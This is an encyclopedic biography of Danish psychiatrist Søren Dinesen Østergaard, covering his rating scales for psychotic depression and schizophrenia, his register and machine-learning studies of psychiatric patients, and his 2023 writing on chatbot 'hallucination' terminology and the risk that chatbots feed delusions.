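# Søren Dinesen Østergaard: psychiatrist, depression researcher and commentator on chatbot risk

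## Medical training, academic posts and journal editing

Søren Dinesen Østergaard (born 1980) is a Danish psychiatrist, a professor at Aarhus University and the head of a research unit at Aarhus University Hospital – Psychiatry. Psychiatrists know him mainly for developing and shortening the scales that clinicians use to measure how ill a patient is, especially in psychotic depression and schizophrenia. He became known to a wider public for warning in August 2023 that AI chatbots such as ChatGPT might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, a question he has returned to repeatedly since.

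Psychosis is a state in which a person loses contact with reality, typically with delusions or hallucinations (perceptions, such as voices, that have no outside source). A delusion is a fixed false belief. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, emphasizes the fixity, describing delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence" (quoted in the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*). Mania is a period of abnormally elevated or irritable mood and high energy, sometimes with delusions, and is characteristic of bipolar disorder.

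Psychotic depression is severe depression with delusions or hallucinations, which often reflect the depression's themes. Hansen (2015), in *Depression researcher receives American award*, gives two examples. One is a physically healthy patient who insists they are about to die of cancer and believes they can see the tumour growing in their stomach. The other is a thrifty, well-off pensioner who maintains that their extravagant spending caused the global financial crisis.

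Psychiatrists use rating scales to measure how ill such patients are. A rating scale is a fixed set of symptoms with rules for scoring each one. A specialist conducts a structured interview, scores each symptom by its severity and adds up the scores into a total that represents the overall severity of the illness. Psychometrics is the study of whether a scale measures what it is meant to measure, and how reliably.

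### Medical degree, early research and the PhD

Østergaard received his medical degree from Aarhus University in 2009, according to *Søren Dinesen Østergaard*, a profile from Psykiatriveka, a Norwegian psychiatry meeting. As a newly qualified doctor in psychiatry, he noticed that his colleagues had no method for measuring the severity of psychotic depression. This troubled him because these patients have a high risk of suicide, and he made it the subject of a research project.

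He did part of that research away from Aarhus. *Persistent delusional theme over 13 episodes of psychotic depression* (Østergaard, Leadholm and Rothschild, 2013), which describes a single patient's history, lists three affiliations for him: the Unit for Psychiatric Research at Aalborg Psychiatric Hospital in northern Denmark, the Institute of Clinical Medicine in Aarhus, and the Depression Clinical and Research Program at Massachusetts General Hospital, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston. The American connection mattered later, when he developed his rating scale with colleagues at several North American university hospitals. The scale's original version is in English.

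For the 2013 report, Østergaard and his co-authors reviewed the medical file of "Ms. J", a 45-year-old woman with repeated episodes of psychotic depression. The delusional theme of her first episode returned in several later ones. During most of her admissions she received electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors induce a brief seizure under anaesthesia, and her depression, psychosis and catatonia (a disturbance of movement and responsiveness) all improved markedly. They concluded that psychotic depression can keep the same form over many years, and that doctors need to recognise the psychotic symptoms to choose the right treatment. A single case cannot show how common this pattern is. For questions of frequency, Østergaard was already studying much larger groups, including 14,529 patients with bipolar disorder in a study he published with four colleagues the same year.

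He defended his PhD thesis at the hospital in Risskov, a suburb of Aarhus, on 28 May 2014. Nielsen (2014), in *PhD defence*, gives its title as *Unipolar Psychotic Depression: Risk factors, Psychometrics and Bipolar conversion*. "Unipolar" means that the patients had had depression but no mania, and "bipolar conversion" refers to patients whose diagnosis changes because they later become manic. "Psychometrics" covers the work he became known for, the Psychotic Depression Assessment Scale (PDAS).

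### From assistant professor to a chair

By April 2015 Østergaard was an assistant professor at Aarhus University's Department of Clinical Medicine and worked day to day at the hospital in Risskov. A year later he was an associate professor at the university and a member of the hospital's research unit for psychoses (Hansen, 2016, *Talent prize goes to young researcher into depression*).

From 1 October 2017 to 30 September 2018, Østergaard held a Jens Christian Skou fellowship at the Aarhus Institute of Advanced Studies (AIAS), which invites researchers to work on their own projects for a limited period. Skou fellowships are reserved for Aarhus University's own staff, and only three of the fifteen fellowships that began that October were of this kind. He remained an associate professor of translational psychiatry during the fellowship. Translational research follows a finding from the laboratory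 to the treatment of patients and on to public health, and AIAS described his project as including studies of "genes, animals, humans and the entire Danish population". Studying the whole population is possible because Denmark keeps nationwide registers of its residents' contacts with the health services. Østergaard has used these registers throughout his career to study who falls ill and what happens to them afterwards.

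Østergaard became a professor halfway through the fellowship. On 4 April 2018, Fischel (2018), in *New Aarhus professor will strengthen treatment of mental disorders*, announced him as a new professor of clinical medicine at the university and at the hospital's department for depression and anxiety disorders, also called the Department of Affective Disorders in English. He still held the chair in August 2026, when his Aarhus University profile, *Søren Dinesen Østergaard*, also described him as head of the department's research unit. The profile lists his areas of expertise as psychiatry, clinical psychometrics, epidemiology and artificial intelligence, the last of which the 2018 announcement did not mention.

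### Measurement-based treatment

The stated purpose of the new chair was research into measurement-based treatment. According to Fischel, the reason is that doctors know little about the processes that lead to mental disorders, which makes treatment hard to target. Psychiatrists often cannot tell beforehand whether a drug for psychosis or depression will suit a patient. They have to watch how the patient responds, and measurement-based treatment makes this routine.

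At the start of treatment, the clinician scores the patient's symptoms on a rating scale, records any side effects and asks about general well-being. Some weeks later, the clinician repeats these measurements and compares the results. If the symptoms have eased and the patient tolerates the drug, the treatment continues. If the scores have hardly changed, a different dose or drug may be worth trying. The cycle then repeats. All three measurements are necessary because one can improve while another doesn't. For example, a patient whose voices have faded but who has gained a lot of weight and feels no better about life would count as a success on the symptom scale alone.

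The standard scale for schizophrenia, the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), has 30 items, and its interview takes about an hour. *Inter-rater reliability of PANSS-6 schizophrenia severity ratings* (Kølbæk, Bech and colleagues, 2018), which Østergaard co-wrote, points out that this is too long for routine use on a ward. Østergaard and his group had been working since 2016 on a version that clinicians could fit into a working day. This version, the PANSS-6, keeps six items: delusions, disorganised thinking, hallucinations, blunted emotion, social withdrawal and lack of spontaneity in conversation. The group also wrote a short interview to go with it, called SNAPSI.

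The PANSS-6, a short rating scale, is of little use if staff give the same patient different scores. *Standardized training in the rating of the six-item positive and negative syndrome scale* describes how 104 staff members at Østergaard's hospital learned to use it from videos. They first rated one filmed interview with no preparation. Then they watched an introduction to the theory and rated five more, seeing the reference scores after each. By the end, 72% scored within the acceptable margin of two points on every item and six points on the total.

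That average combines very different results for doctors and psychologists, 91% of whom met the standard, and nurses, only 60% of whom did. The margin was also fairly wide, since PANSS-6 totals range only from 6 to 42. If a patient's score drops by five points between two interviews, the patient may have improved, or the first rater may have scored more severely. The evidence that the training makes measurement-based treatment feasible is therefore stronger for doctors and psychologists than for nurses, who spend the most time with inpatients.

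*Treatment of schizophrenia evaluated via the pharmacopsychometric triangle*, published in 2023, applied the scale to patients. Trained raters interviewed each patient as close to admission and discharge as possible, and also questioned a staff member who knew the patient. The study assessed well-being and everyday functioning as well as symptoms. Agreement between the raters on the total score was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement; this is respectable but leaves room for error in any one patient. Two measurements per admission can show whether people leave hospital better than they came. Adjusting treatment while it is under way, the aim of the 2018 chair, requires more frequent measurements. Trials comparing this approach with ordinary care would be needed to show whether it helps patients recover faster or more fully.

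In 2023, the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which includes Aarhus, were nonetheless introducing regular measurements with SNAPSI and the PANSS-6 for people with schizophrenia.

### Prizes and grants

Østergaard has won nearly all of his prizes for this line of work. The American Society of Clinical Psychopharmacology gave him its New Investigator Award in 2015 for the PDAS. In 2016, the Erhoff Foundation gave him its Talent Prize of DKK 50,000, citing the scale among his contributions.

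Østergaard received three larger sums in the autumn of 2020. The Lundbeck Foundation, a Danish funder of brain research, awarded him its Young Investigator Prize of DKK 1 million for new tools that measure how severe a psychiatric disorder is and how well treatment works, according to Aarhus University's *Psychiatry research leads to major scientific award* (2020). The foundation also gave him a DKK 5.1 million grant for a project using artificial intelligence to investigate why people with serious mental disorders live on average 10 to 20 years less than the rest of the population, according to Hansen (2020), in *Researchers from Health receive DKK 20 million for neuro research*. In November, he received the Jorck Foundation Research Prize for the first scale for the severity of psychotic depression and for the shortened schizophrenia scale, according to Eriksen (2020), in *Psychiatry professor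 receives the Jorck Foundation Research Prize 2020*. The prize included DKK 200,000 for travel and DKK 300,000 for further research, including studies of how the COVID-19 pandemic and terrorist attacks affect mental health.

Østergaard received the 2023 Lewis Alan Opler Prize from the International Society for CNS Clinical Trials and Methodology (ISCTM), a body concerned with how researchers test treatments for brain disorders. The prize is for innovation in measurement and for promoting treatment and recovery in underserved populations. It was a fitting award because Opler, an American psychiatrist, co-created the PANSS, and Østergaard's group had cut that scale from thirty items to six. ISCTM's *2023 Lewis A. Opler Prize Presentation* (2023) lists the PDAS first among his achievements. According to Aarhus University's *Professor receives prize for research into the measurement of symptoms*,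 he was the first winner from outside the United States. The same article reports two things that arguably matter more than the prize. SNAPSI existed in 19 languages by then, and the American Psychiatric Association's treatment guideline for schizophrenia mentioned the PANSS-6 as an alternative to the full scale.

The William Nielsen Foundation gave Østergaard its honorary award, worth DKK 150,000, for developing, improving and putting into use measurement tools for psychiatry. Aarhus University's *Professor receives honorary award for contributions to psychiatric research* describes his latest project at the time, a new direction in his research, as an attempt to use machine learning to predict the course of patients' illness from their electronic medical records alone.

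Most of these accounts come from the university that employs him, and the coverage of the Lundbeck awards draws on the foundation's press material, so their superlatives deserve some caution. They are more useful as a record of what the juries rewarded, namely scales and interviews that other clinicians could use.

### Journal editing

Østergaard has edited journals for most of his research career. By 2012, two years before he finished his PhD, he was on the editorial board of *Acta Neuropsychiatrica*, according to the front matter of volume 24, issue 4. The journal belongs to the Scandinavian College of Neuropsychopharmacology (SCNP), and its editor-in-chief, Gregers Wegener, is also at Aarhus University. It publishes research on bringing laboratory discoveries into clinical use, the field of Østergaard's later fellowship. He was still an ordinary board member in 2015, but by 2017 he was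 one of five associate editors, according to the back matter of volume 29, issue S1. Associate editors at scientific journals typically handle individual manuscripts, finding reviewers and weighing their reports, whereas board members mostly advise.

As of September 2025, he was also deputy editor of *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*, a general psychiatry journal.

His editing shifted towards technology as his own interests did. He and Lasse Hansen were guest editors of an *Acta Neuropsychiatrica* special issue on digital mental health, with submissions due in June 2023. The flyer calling for papers invited reviews and empirical studies. It acknowledged the many studies that found promise in digital tools for assessing and treating mental illness, as well as studies critical of their "indiscriminate use".

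## The rating scale for psychotic depression

When Østergaard began his PhD research, psychiatrists measured depression and psychosis on separate scales. They used the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale to follow patients on antidepressants and the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale (BPRS) to follow patients on antipsychotics. Patients with psychotic depression often take both kinds of drug and have symptoms measured by both scales.

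Suppose a man with psychotic depression is convinced that his neighbours are poisoning his water. After some weeks of treatment he sleeps through the night, eats properly and feels less sad, but he still won't drink from the tap. His total on the usual 17-item Hamilton scale (HAM-D17) will have fallen a long way, because it counts sleep, appetite and mood but hardly reflects his belief about the water. The scale registers delusions mainly at the top end of items about something else. For example, Journal of Psychiatry Reform's *Psychotic Depression* (2018) describes the severe end of the guilt item as delusional. A doctor who relied on the total could conclude that this man had recovered.

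### Why six Hamilton items and not seventeen

Østergaard took only six of Hamilton's items for the depressive half of his scale. The choice goes back to Per Bech, a Danish psychiatrist who worked on the measurement of depression from the 1970s and co-wrote many of Østergaard's papers. In 1975 and 1981, Bech and his colleagues tested the HAM-D17 against two requirements. Its total had to agree with experienced clinicians' judgement of how depressed a patient was, and each item had to add information about the same condition, a property called unidimensionality or scalability. Without this property, a six-point fall may reflect better mood in one patient and better digestion in another.

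Østergaard (2017) writes in *Do not blame the SSRIs* that the HAM-D17 failed on both counts, but that the six items that form the HAM-D6 passed: depressed mood, guilt, work and interests, psychomotor retardation (slowed thought and movement), psychic anxiety, and general somatic symptoms such as tiredness.

Østergaard wrote that letter to defend the SSRIs, the most common class of antidepressants. The Danish researcher Janus Jakobsen and colleagues had just pooled the placebo-controlled trials and found that the drugs lowered Hamilton scores by only 1.94 points more than placebo. They considered anything under 3 points too small to matter to patients. Østergaard replied that three Hamilton items that the HAM-D6 omits (gastrointestinal symptoms, genital symptoms and weight loss) overlap with common side effects of SSRIs. A drug can therefore add points to the total while lifting a patient's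 mood.

He has supported the short scale in several other papers. In *Fewer study participants needed to demonstrate superior antidepressant efficacy*, Østergaard, Bech and Miskowiak argued that trials using it could enrol fewer people. *A Systematic Review of the Clinimetric Properties of the 6-Item Version* (2017), which Østergaard and Bech co-wrote, drew on 51 articles and rated the HAM-D6 above the HAM-D17 and a popular rival, the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS). In *Do side effects of antidepressants impact efficacy estimates* (2021), Hieronymus, Lisinski and colleagues, including Østergaard, pooled data on individual patients from trials with 4,647 participants to examine the overlap between side effects and Hamilton scores.

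Hengartner, Jakobsen and colleagues (2020) responded in *Efficacy of new-generation antidepressants assessed with the Montgomery-Asberg Depression Rating Scale*. They reasoned that if the HAM-D17 hides the benefit of antidepressants, a better scale should reveal it. They compared 109 trials that used the HAM-D17 with 28 that used the MADRS, which they regard as the gold standard. The drugs' advantage over placebo was nearly the same on both scales, at 0.27 standard deviations on the HAM-D17 and 0.30 on the MADRS. They also suspected selective reporting in a review by Bech, which reported an average advantage of 0.44 on his subscale, whereas a more comprehensive meta-analysis had found 0.35.

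The tie would not have persuaded Østergaard, who had already written in his letter that the MADRS has equivalent faults. And 0.35 is higher than the 0.27 that the same meta-analysis found for the full scale. But the gain is modest, and it is unclear whether the average patient would notice the drug's effect.

Researchers who examined the scores of 6,843 participants in 20 antidepressant trials raised a more basic objection. Byrne, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the psychometric structure of the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression*, concluded that neither the full scale nor any shortened version is suitable for trials. Byrne, Boland and colleagues (2025), in *Applying advanced psychometric approaches yields differential randomized trial effect sizes*, shortened the scale by three statistical methods and recalculated the drugs' effect each time. Factor analysis increased the estimated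 effect by 10 to 15%, and network analysis reduced it by 15 to 16%. Item response theory, the family of methods that Østergaard's group uses, changed it by 3% at most. Each method selected its own items, so the study did not directly test Bech's six, but it does show that a psychometrically better scale does not necessarily produce a larger estimate of a drug's effect.

There is another reason to prefer the short scale in psychotic depression, whoever is right about SSRIs. Many of these patients take olanzapine, an antipsychotic that commonly causes weight gain and sleepiness. On the HAM-D17, these side effects can look like recovery from weight loss and insomnia, in which case the full scale would overstate the treatment's benefit.

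### Building the PDAS

Østergaard built his scale, the PDAS, from existing data, without having to recruit patients. A North American drug trial, the Study of Pharmacotherapy of Psychotic Depression (STOP-PD), had already collected Hamilton and BPRS scores for a large group of people with the illness. He and the trial's investigators combined the HAM-D6 with five BPRS items and checked how the 11 items performed together.

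In *Measuring psychotic depression* (2013), they compared changes in the 11-item total with clinicians' ratings of overall improvement and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.78 in size. They also calculated Loevinger's coefficient, a measure of whether items form a single ladder, so that patients with the rarer, graver symptoms also have the commoner ones. The calculation counts the answers that break the order:

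H = 1 − (violations observed ÷ violations expected if the items were unrelated)

The coefficient is 1 when the items form a perfect ladder and 0 when they are unrelated. Researchers usually require at least 0.40 before treating a total score as a measure of one thing. The new scale narrowly passed, at 0.41. The HAM-D6 also passed, but the HAM-D17 did not.

The items come from scales with different ranges, so the clinician has to convert some scores before adding them up. Jalenques, Rachez and colleagues (2021) describe the conversion in *Cross-cultural evaluation of the French version of the Delusion Assessment Scale (DAS)*. BPRS items run from 1 (absent) to 7, so the clinician subtracts 1 from each score and multiplies the result by 2/3 to get a number from 0 to 4. The Hamilton general somatic item stops at 2, so the clinician doubles it. The other five Hamilton items already run from 0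 to 4. The highest possible total is 44.

Take an invented patient, a bookkeeper who is certain that she has ruined her firm and that the police are on their way. On admission her scores might look like this:

| Item | Origin | Clinician's score | Points in the PDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | HAM-D6 | 3 | 3 |
| Guilt feelings | HAM-D6 | 4 | 4 |
| Work and activities | HAM-D6 | 3 | 3 |
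| Psychomotor retardation | HAM-D6 | 2 | 2 |
| Psychic anxiety | HAM-D6 | 2 | 2 |
| General somatic symptoms | HAM-D6 | 1 | 2 |
| Emotional withdrawal | BPRS | 4 | 2 |
| Suspiciousness | BPRS | 3 | 1.33 |
| Hallucinatory behaviour | BPRS | 1 | 0 |
| Unusual thought content | BPRS | 6 | 3.33 |
| Blunted affect | BPRS | 4 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **24.67** |

"Unusual thought content" is the BPRS item for delusions, and "blunted affect" means a narrowed range of emotional expression.

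Doctors need reference points to interpret a PDAS total. Østergaard, Rothschild and colleagues (2016), in *Establishing the cut-off score for remission and severity-ranges*, took these from STOP-PD, where clinicians had also given each patient a single rating of overall severity. For each pair of neighbouring severity levels, the researchers looked for the PDAS total that best separated the two groups of patients. A total below 8 corresponded to remission, 8–15 to mild illness, 16–23 to moderate illness and anything above 23, including the bookkeeper's 24.67, to severe illness.

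Suppose that six weeks later her mood, energy and interest in life have returned to normal and she is no longer anxious, but she is as sure as ever that she ruined the firm. She still scores 4 for guilt and 6 for unusual thought content, and the lowest possible score on everything else. Her total is 4 + 3.33 = 7.33, which counts as remission.

Her delusion counts on two items because it concerns guilt. A delusion that affected only one item would add at most 4 points, so a patient could have several mild symptoms as well and still meet the cut-off. The man who fears for his tap water might score 6 on both suspiciousness and unusual thought content, for a total of 6.67. Few real patients would score on so few items, since someone who expects to be arrested is usually anxious too, and one extra point would raise the bookkeeper's total to 8.33. But a patient can meet the cut-off and still have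 a strong delusion, so a clinician should check the separate items for delusions, hallucinations, suspiciousness and guilt before declaring a remission.

### The olanzapine and sertraline trial

STOP-PD had compared olanzapine plus sertraline, an SSRI, in 129 patients with olanzapine plus a placebo in 130. In *Measuring treatment response in psychotic depression*, Østergaard, Meyers and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the results using the HAM-D17, the HAM-D6 and the PDAS. The sertraline combination did better on all three scales.

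The PDAS could detect a difference between treatments, but so could the scales it was meant to improve on. The comparison was also a weak test of the five BPRS items, which measure psychotic symptoms. Both groups took the antipsychotic and only the antidepressant differed, so much of the difference would probably appear in the depressive symptoms that the HAM-D6 already covers. A trial that varied the antipsychotic would have tested the BPRS items more rigorously.

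The same paper provides the better argument for the PDAS. At their last assessment in the trial, 45% of the participants were still at least "probable psychotic", and a scale that measures only depression gives little indication of whether these people have lost their delusions.

When the 2016 group used a PDAS total below 8 as the outcome, the combination again did significantly better than olanzapine alone. This result is not fully independent, because the cut-off came from the same trial. In both papers, the researchers acknowledged that STOP-PD "was not designed specifically to answer the research questions".

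### Danish and French patients

The scale therefore needed testing on people outside the trial. For *Clinical and psychometric validation of the psychotic depression assessment scale*, Østergaard, Pedersen and colleagues (2015) filmed interviews with patients at Danish psychiatric hospitals, 39 with unipolar and nine with bipolar psychotic depression. Two experienced psychiatrists watched the recordings and judged how ill each patient was overall, which provided the standard of comparison. Two other raters, both young physicians, scored 27 separate symptoms, including the 11 in the PDAS.

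The overall judgements correlated well with the totals for the PDAS and its two subscales, at 0.78 to 0.85. Changes over time correlated about as well, at 0.72 to 0.86, and all three sets of items passed the test of unidimensionality. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 48 patients, and several of the researchers had helped develop the scale, but this is the most direct evidence that its total matches a psychiatrist's judgement.

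The French results are more mixed. Jalenques and colleagues had psychiatrists assess 94 inpatients shortly after admission. A second psychiatrist also assessed the 26 who consented, and the two sets of PDAS scores agreed reasonably well, at 0.78. But Loevinger's coefficient was only 0.28, and Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the items rise and fall together, was 0.52, below the usual minimum of 0.70. The 11 items split into five clusters that did not correlate with one another, and no cluster combined Hamilton items with BPRS items.

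Jalenques and colleagues suggest that their patients were too alike. When everyone in a sample is about equally ill, scores on the items vary little together. Their psychiatrists also took the 11 scores from the two full scales instead of using the interview that Østergaard's group had written for the PDAS. The first explanation is plausible because an earlier study of that interview, by Köse Çinar and Østergaard, found a coefficient of 0.17 at the start of treatment and one above 0.40 at the end, when some patients had recovered and others had not. Bech (2018), in *The Psychotic Depression Assessment Scale (PDAS) in measurement-based care of patients*, mentioned only the favourable result, together with a remission rate of 74% among patients who had mostly received electroconvulsive therapy. Bech, who died in May 2018, a month before the editorial appeared, knew of no other scale for measuring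 the outcome of treatment in psychotic depression.

The PDAS total is more trustworthy as a measure of change than as a description of a patient on admission, because two people admitted with the same total may have quite different illnesses.

In the French data, the psychiatrists judged 88 of the 94 patients to be at least markedly ill, yet the median PDAS total was 21.7, which the published ranges class as moderate. Those ranges come from one North American trial and may not suit every hospital. The study required every patient to have at least one definite delusion, but 16% scored zero on both hallucinations and unusual thought content, the scale's item for delusions. Their psychiatrists may have counted the delusion under guilt or suspiciousness instead.

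### When the diagnosis changes to bipolar disorder

The PDAS has no item for elevated mood, so it cannot show that a patient is becoming manic. In his thesis, *Unipolar Psychotic Depression* (2014), Østergaard used Denmark's registers to study that possibility, which matters because bipolar disorder is treated differently.

*Risk factors for conversion from unipolar psychotic depression to bipolar disorder* (2014) followed 8,588 people diagnosed with psychotic depression between 1995 and 2007. Follow-up ended with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, death, loss of contact or the end of 2007. Of these people, 609 (7.1%) developed bipolar disorder.

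The researchers then looked for characteristics associated with a higher risk after adjusting for the others. People on a disability pension had 55% higher odds of conversion, and people who lived alone had 29% higher odds. Each earlier episode of depression raised the odds by about 2%. Each additional year of age at onset lowered them by about 1%, so a patient who fell ill at 30 had about 20% higher odds than one who fell ill at 50. These are only associations, and a disability pension may simply indicate that someone had already been seriously ill for a long time. None of the differences is large enough to predict which patients will become manic.

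The figure of 7.1% is almost certainly too low as an estimate of long-term risk, because the study followed people diagnosed in 1995 for up to thirteen years but those diagnosed in late 2007 for only weeks. *Diagnostic Conversion From Psychotic Unipolar Depression to Bipolar and Psychotic Disorders* (2026) largely avoids this problem. It used Swedish registers to follow 7,836 people diagnosed between 2005 and 2011 until the end of 2021, which gave at least ten years of follow-up for anyone who did not die or change diagnosis first. It estimated that 14.7% converted to bipolar disorder, about twice the Danish share.

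Part of that difference may reflect how doctors record diagnoses. When the Swedish researchers required two diagnoses at least a year apart, to exclude passing errors, the share fell to 9.8%. Conversion was again more common among younger patients.

The Swedish researchers also counted later diagnoses of psychotic disorders, which the Danish study had not set out to measure. More patients were later diagnosed with a psychotic disorder (17.5%) than with bipolar disorder, though the two were about equal under the stricter rule. Between 19% and 29% of patients received one or the other diagnosis within 17 years. After a first episode, especially in a young adult, the diagnosis of psychotic depression is therefore worth keeping under review even when the symptoms have gone.

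## From machine learning on patient records to the 2023 chatbot warning

The register studies of psychotic depression described groups of patients. Østergaard's team turned to machine learning to make predictions about individuals. A program searches thousands of past cases for combinations of facts that tended to precede an outcome, and researchers apply those patterns to new patients.

The group was applying machine learning to patient records well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In 2019 Østergaard and four colleagues published a model that used medical records to predict mechanical restraint, in which staff strap a patient down with belts. One of the four, Kristoffer Nielbo, later joined him in writing about the language of AI errors. *Predicting involuntary admission among patients with psychotic disorder* (Perfalk, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) described the next plan. The researchers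 had obtained the records of more than 120,000 psychiatric patients and intended to predict which of those with a psychotic disorder would be admitted to hospital against their will. The results came out after Østergaard's 2023 warning about chatbots.

### Predicting involuntary admission

Hospitals admit people involuntarily if those people urgently need treatment but are too ill, typically with psychosis, to consent. The experience can be traumatic. If staff knew who was at risk of involuntary admission, they could agree a crisis plan with the patient or offer more outpatient care.

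In *Predicting involuntary admission following inpatient psychiatric treatment using machine learning*, Perfalk, Damgaard and colleagues (2024) widened the plan to adults with any psychiatric diagnosis. They used only what staff in the Central Denmark Region had recorded in patient records between 2013 and 2021. They derived 694 predictors from the structured fields, including diagnoses, medication, blood tests, earlier coercion, suicide risk assessments and HAM-D17 scores. Another 1,134 came from the text of clinical notes. Most of these reflected how often particular words and phrases occurred, and the rest came from a small language model that converts a note into numbers representing its meaning.

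Each time a patient went home after a voluntary admission, the model predicted whether an involuntary one would begin within 180 days. The researchers excluded patients with an involuntary admission in the previous two years, because staff already know that these patients are at risk, and people who receive too many needless alerts stop reading them.

The researchers trained the model on 85% of the patients and tested it on the other 15%, where its AUROC was 0.84. This means that, given one random discharge that led to an involuntary admission and one that did not, the model assigns the first a higher risk 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the same model scored 0.79 in repeated checks during training and the researchers acknowledged that their estimate was imprecise. A version that used only age, sex and diagnoses scored 0.64 in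 those checks, so the rest of the record improved the predictions considerably.

Before a ward can use the model, someone has to decide how many patients to flag, because the AUROC doesn't set that number. Flagging more patients means fewer missed cases but more false alarms. The test covered 6,010 discharges, 277 of which preceded an involuntary admission.

| Share of discharges flagged | Correct alerts | False alarms | Missed |
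|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32 | 29 | 245 |
| 5% | 109 | 192 | 168 |
| 10% | 146 | 455 | 131 |
| 20% | 202 | 1,000 | 75 |

Suppose a ward discharges 100 such patients and uses the model to flag the five at highest risk. About two of those five will return involuntarily, as will roughly three patients the model did not flag. That is far better than picking five patients at random, which would usually identify one or none.

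Whether the alerts are accurate enough depends on how staff use them. A crisis plan does little harm to a patient who turns out not to need it, and there is usually time to make one, since the typical interval between the first alert and admission was 70 days. But almost two-thirds of the alerts were wrong, so they would be a poor reason for any compulsory measure.

Aarhus University's *Artificial intelligence can predict involuntary admission and pave the way for prevention* presents the algorithm as a supplement to clinical assessment and quotes Østergaard calling the work "a major step towards more targeted treatment in the psychiatric service". His claim goes further than the evidence, because Perfalk and colleagues showed that they could predict involuntary admissions but did not test whether an alert prevents any. The model's accuracy also declined gradually as its training data aged,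 so a hospital would have to keep retraining it.

The predictors also reveal little about causes. "Police" and "self-harm" were among the most informative words in the notes, probably because they indicate severe illness. In a simpler model that the researchers ran for comparison, "looking forward to" lowered the predicted risk, which makes sense, but "Thursday" also lowered it, and the researchers found that hard to interpret.

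### Predicting schizophrenia and bipolar disorder

Patients often wait years for a diagnosis of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and many first receive treatment for something else. Lasse Hansen, Østergaard's fellow guest editor on the digital mental health issue, led a study of whether the records could shorten that wait. *JAMA Psychiatry* published it in February 2025. According to Aarhus University's *AI may aid in the timely diagnosis of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder*, the data came from 24,449 patients being treated for other, typically less severe disorders, such as anxiety and depression.

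The inputs again included diagnoses, medication and clinical notes. On the day before each outpatient visit, the model estimated whether the patient would receive either diagnosis within five years. The researchers trained it on some of the region's hospitals and tested it on two others, in Silkeborg and Viborg. This was a harder test than the one for involuntary admission, where the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients. The AUROC fell from 0.70 in training to 0.64 at the two test hospitals, even though all the hospitals belong to one health service and follow the same guidelines. The involuntary-admission model might also lose accuracy if another hospital adopted it.

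Separate models for the two illnesses scored 0.80 for schizophrenia and 0.62 for bipolar disorder. The researchers attribute the difference to greater variation among people with bipolar disorder. Some have full mania, while others have mainly depressive episodes and are hard to distinguish from patients with ordinary depression.

Even the schizophrenia model would be of limited use in a clinic. The medical information service Epocrates gives the model's sensitivity as 19.4% and its positive predictive value as 10.8%. With the threshold set to flag 4% of visits, a clinic would receive 40 alerts per 1,000 visits. About four of the flagged visits would be followed by a schizophrenia diagnosis within five years, and the model would miss about 18 others that were also followed by one. A flagged patient is about five times as likely as the average patient to receive the diagnosis, but probably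 still won't.

Press coverage made the combined model look better than this. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, reported that 13 of every 100 patients labelled high-risk later received one of the two diagnoses, while 95 of every 100 labelled low-risk did not. These are proportions of visits, not patients. The 95 is also close to the rate for all visits, since the study's figures imply that about 94 of every 100 led to neither diagnosis.

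The researchers suggested that an alert should prompt a focused diagnostic interview at the next visit, which seems a proportionate response to a weak signal. The clinical notes made the predictions more accurate but perhaps less useful, because one of the most influential words was "voices", and a doctor who writes about a patient's voices may already suspect schizophrenia. The version without notes was less accurate but tended to flag patients earlier. Østergaard told Aarhus University that the results "show that we are on the right track", which is a fairer description than "major step".

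### Why he objected to "hallucination"

By early 2023 people commonly used "hallucination" for a false answer from an AI chatbot. In May Østergaard and Nielbo, who directs the Center for Humanities Computing at Aarhus University, objected to the term in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* editorial, *False Responses From Artificial Intelligence Models Are Not Hallucinations*. The center's summary, *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, says they object that the word is imprecise and may stigmatise.

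In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception, and a chatbot that cites a non-existent court ruling has not perceived anything. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* had made the same point in April 2023, that a language model has no sense impressions and no beliefs in the ordinary sense. The concern about stigma is presumably that people with schizophrenia live with real hallucinations and gain nothing when others use the name of their symptom for a product's defects.

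Østergaard and Nielbo suggested borrowing terms from logic instead. A "non sequitur" is a conclusion that does not follow from what came before, such as a chatbot's claim that a drug is safe in pregnancy because many people take it. A "hasty generalization" rests on too few cases, such as a claim that every drug of a certain type has a side effect because two of them do. They argued that specific labels would help researchers understand how errors arise and make the models more reliable.

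These labels imply a cause for the error, but someone who sees only the false answer often can't tell what caused it. An invented court ruling also doesn't fit either label well.

Other writers preferred different terms. Undark chose "confabulation", the unknowing production of a false memory to fill a gap. This describes an invented citation better than "hallucination" does, but confabulation is also a psychiatric symptom, so the objection about stigma could apply to it too. Emsley (2023) chose "fabrications and falsifications" in *ChatGPT*, words that usually describe scientific misconduct and suggest an intent to deceive.

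Østergaard and Nielbo were right that "hallucination" is imprecise, but none of the proposed replacements, including theirs, has displaced it. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* still uses it as the main term, while describing existing definitions as varied and sometimes contradictory. Some researchers now reserve "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and also change arbitrarily when someone repeats the same question.

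### The August 2023 editorial

Three months later Østergaard returned to *Schizophrenia Bulletin* with *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?* His own use of ChatGPT and similar programs had prompted the paper, rather than a patient or a dataset. "My gut feeling was that their use could be risky" for people prone to delusions, he recalled in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

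His argument starts from how lifelike the exchanges are. In a passage quoted in Briefly's *The Emerging Problem of "AI Psychosis"*, he wrote that a user "easily gets the impression that there is a real person" replying, despite knowing that there isn't. He thought this cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting ideas, might fuel delusions in people with a greater propensity to psychosis. He did not spell out each step, but a user could resolve the conflict by deciding that a real person is replying, and then start to wonder who it is.

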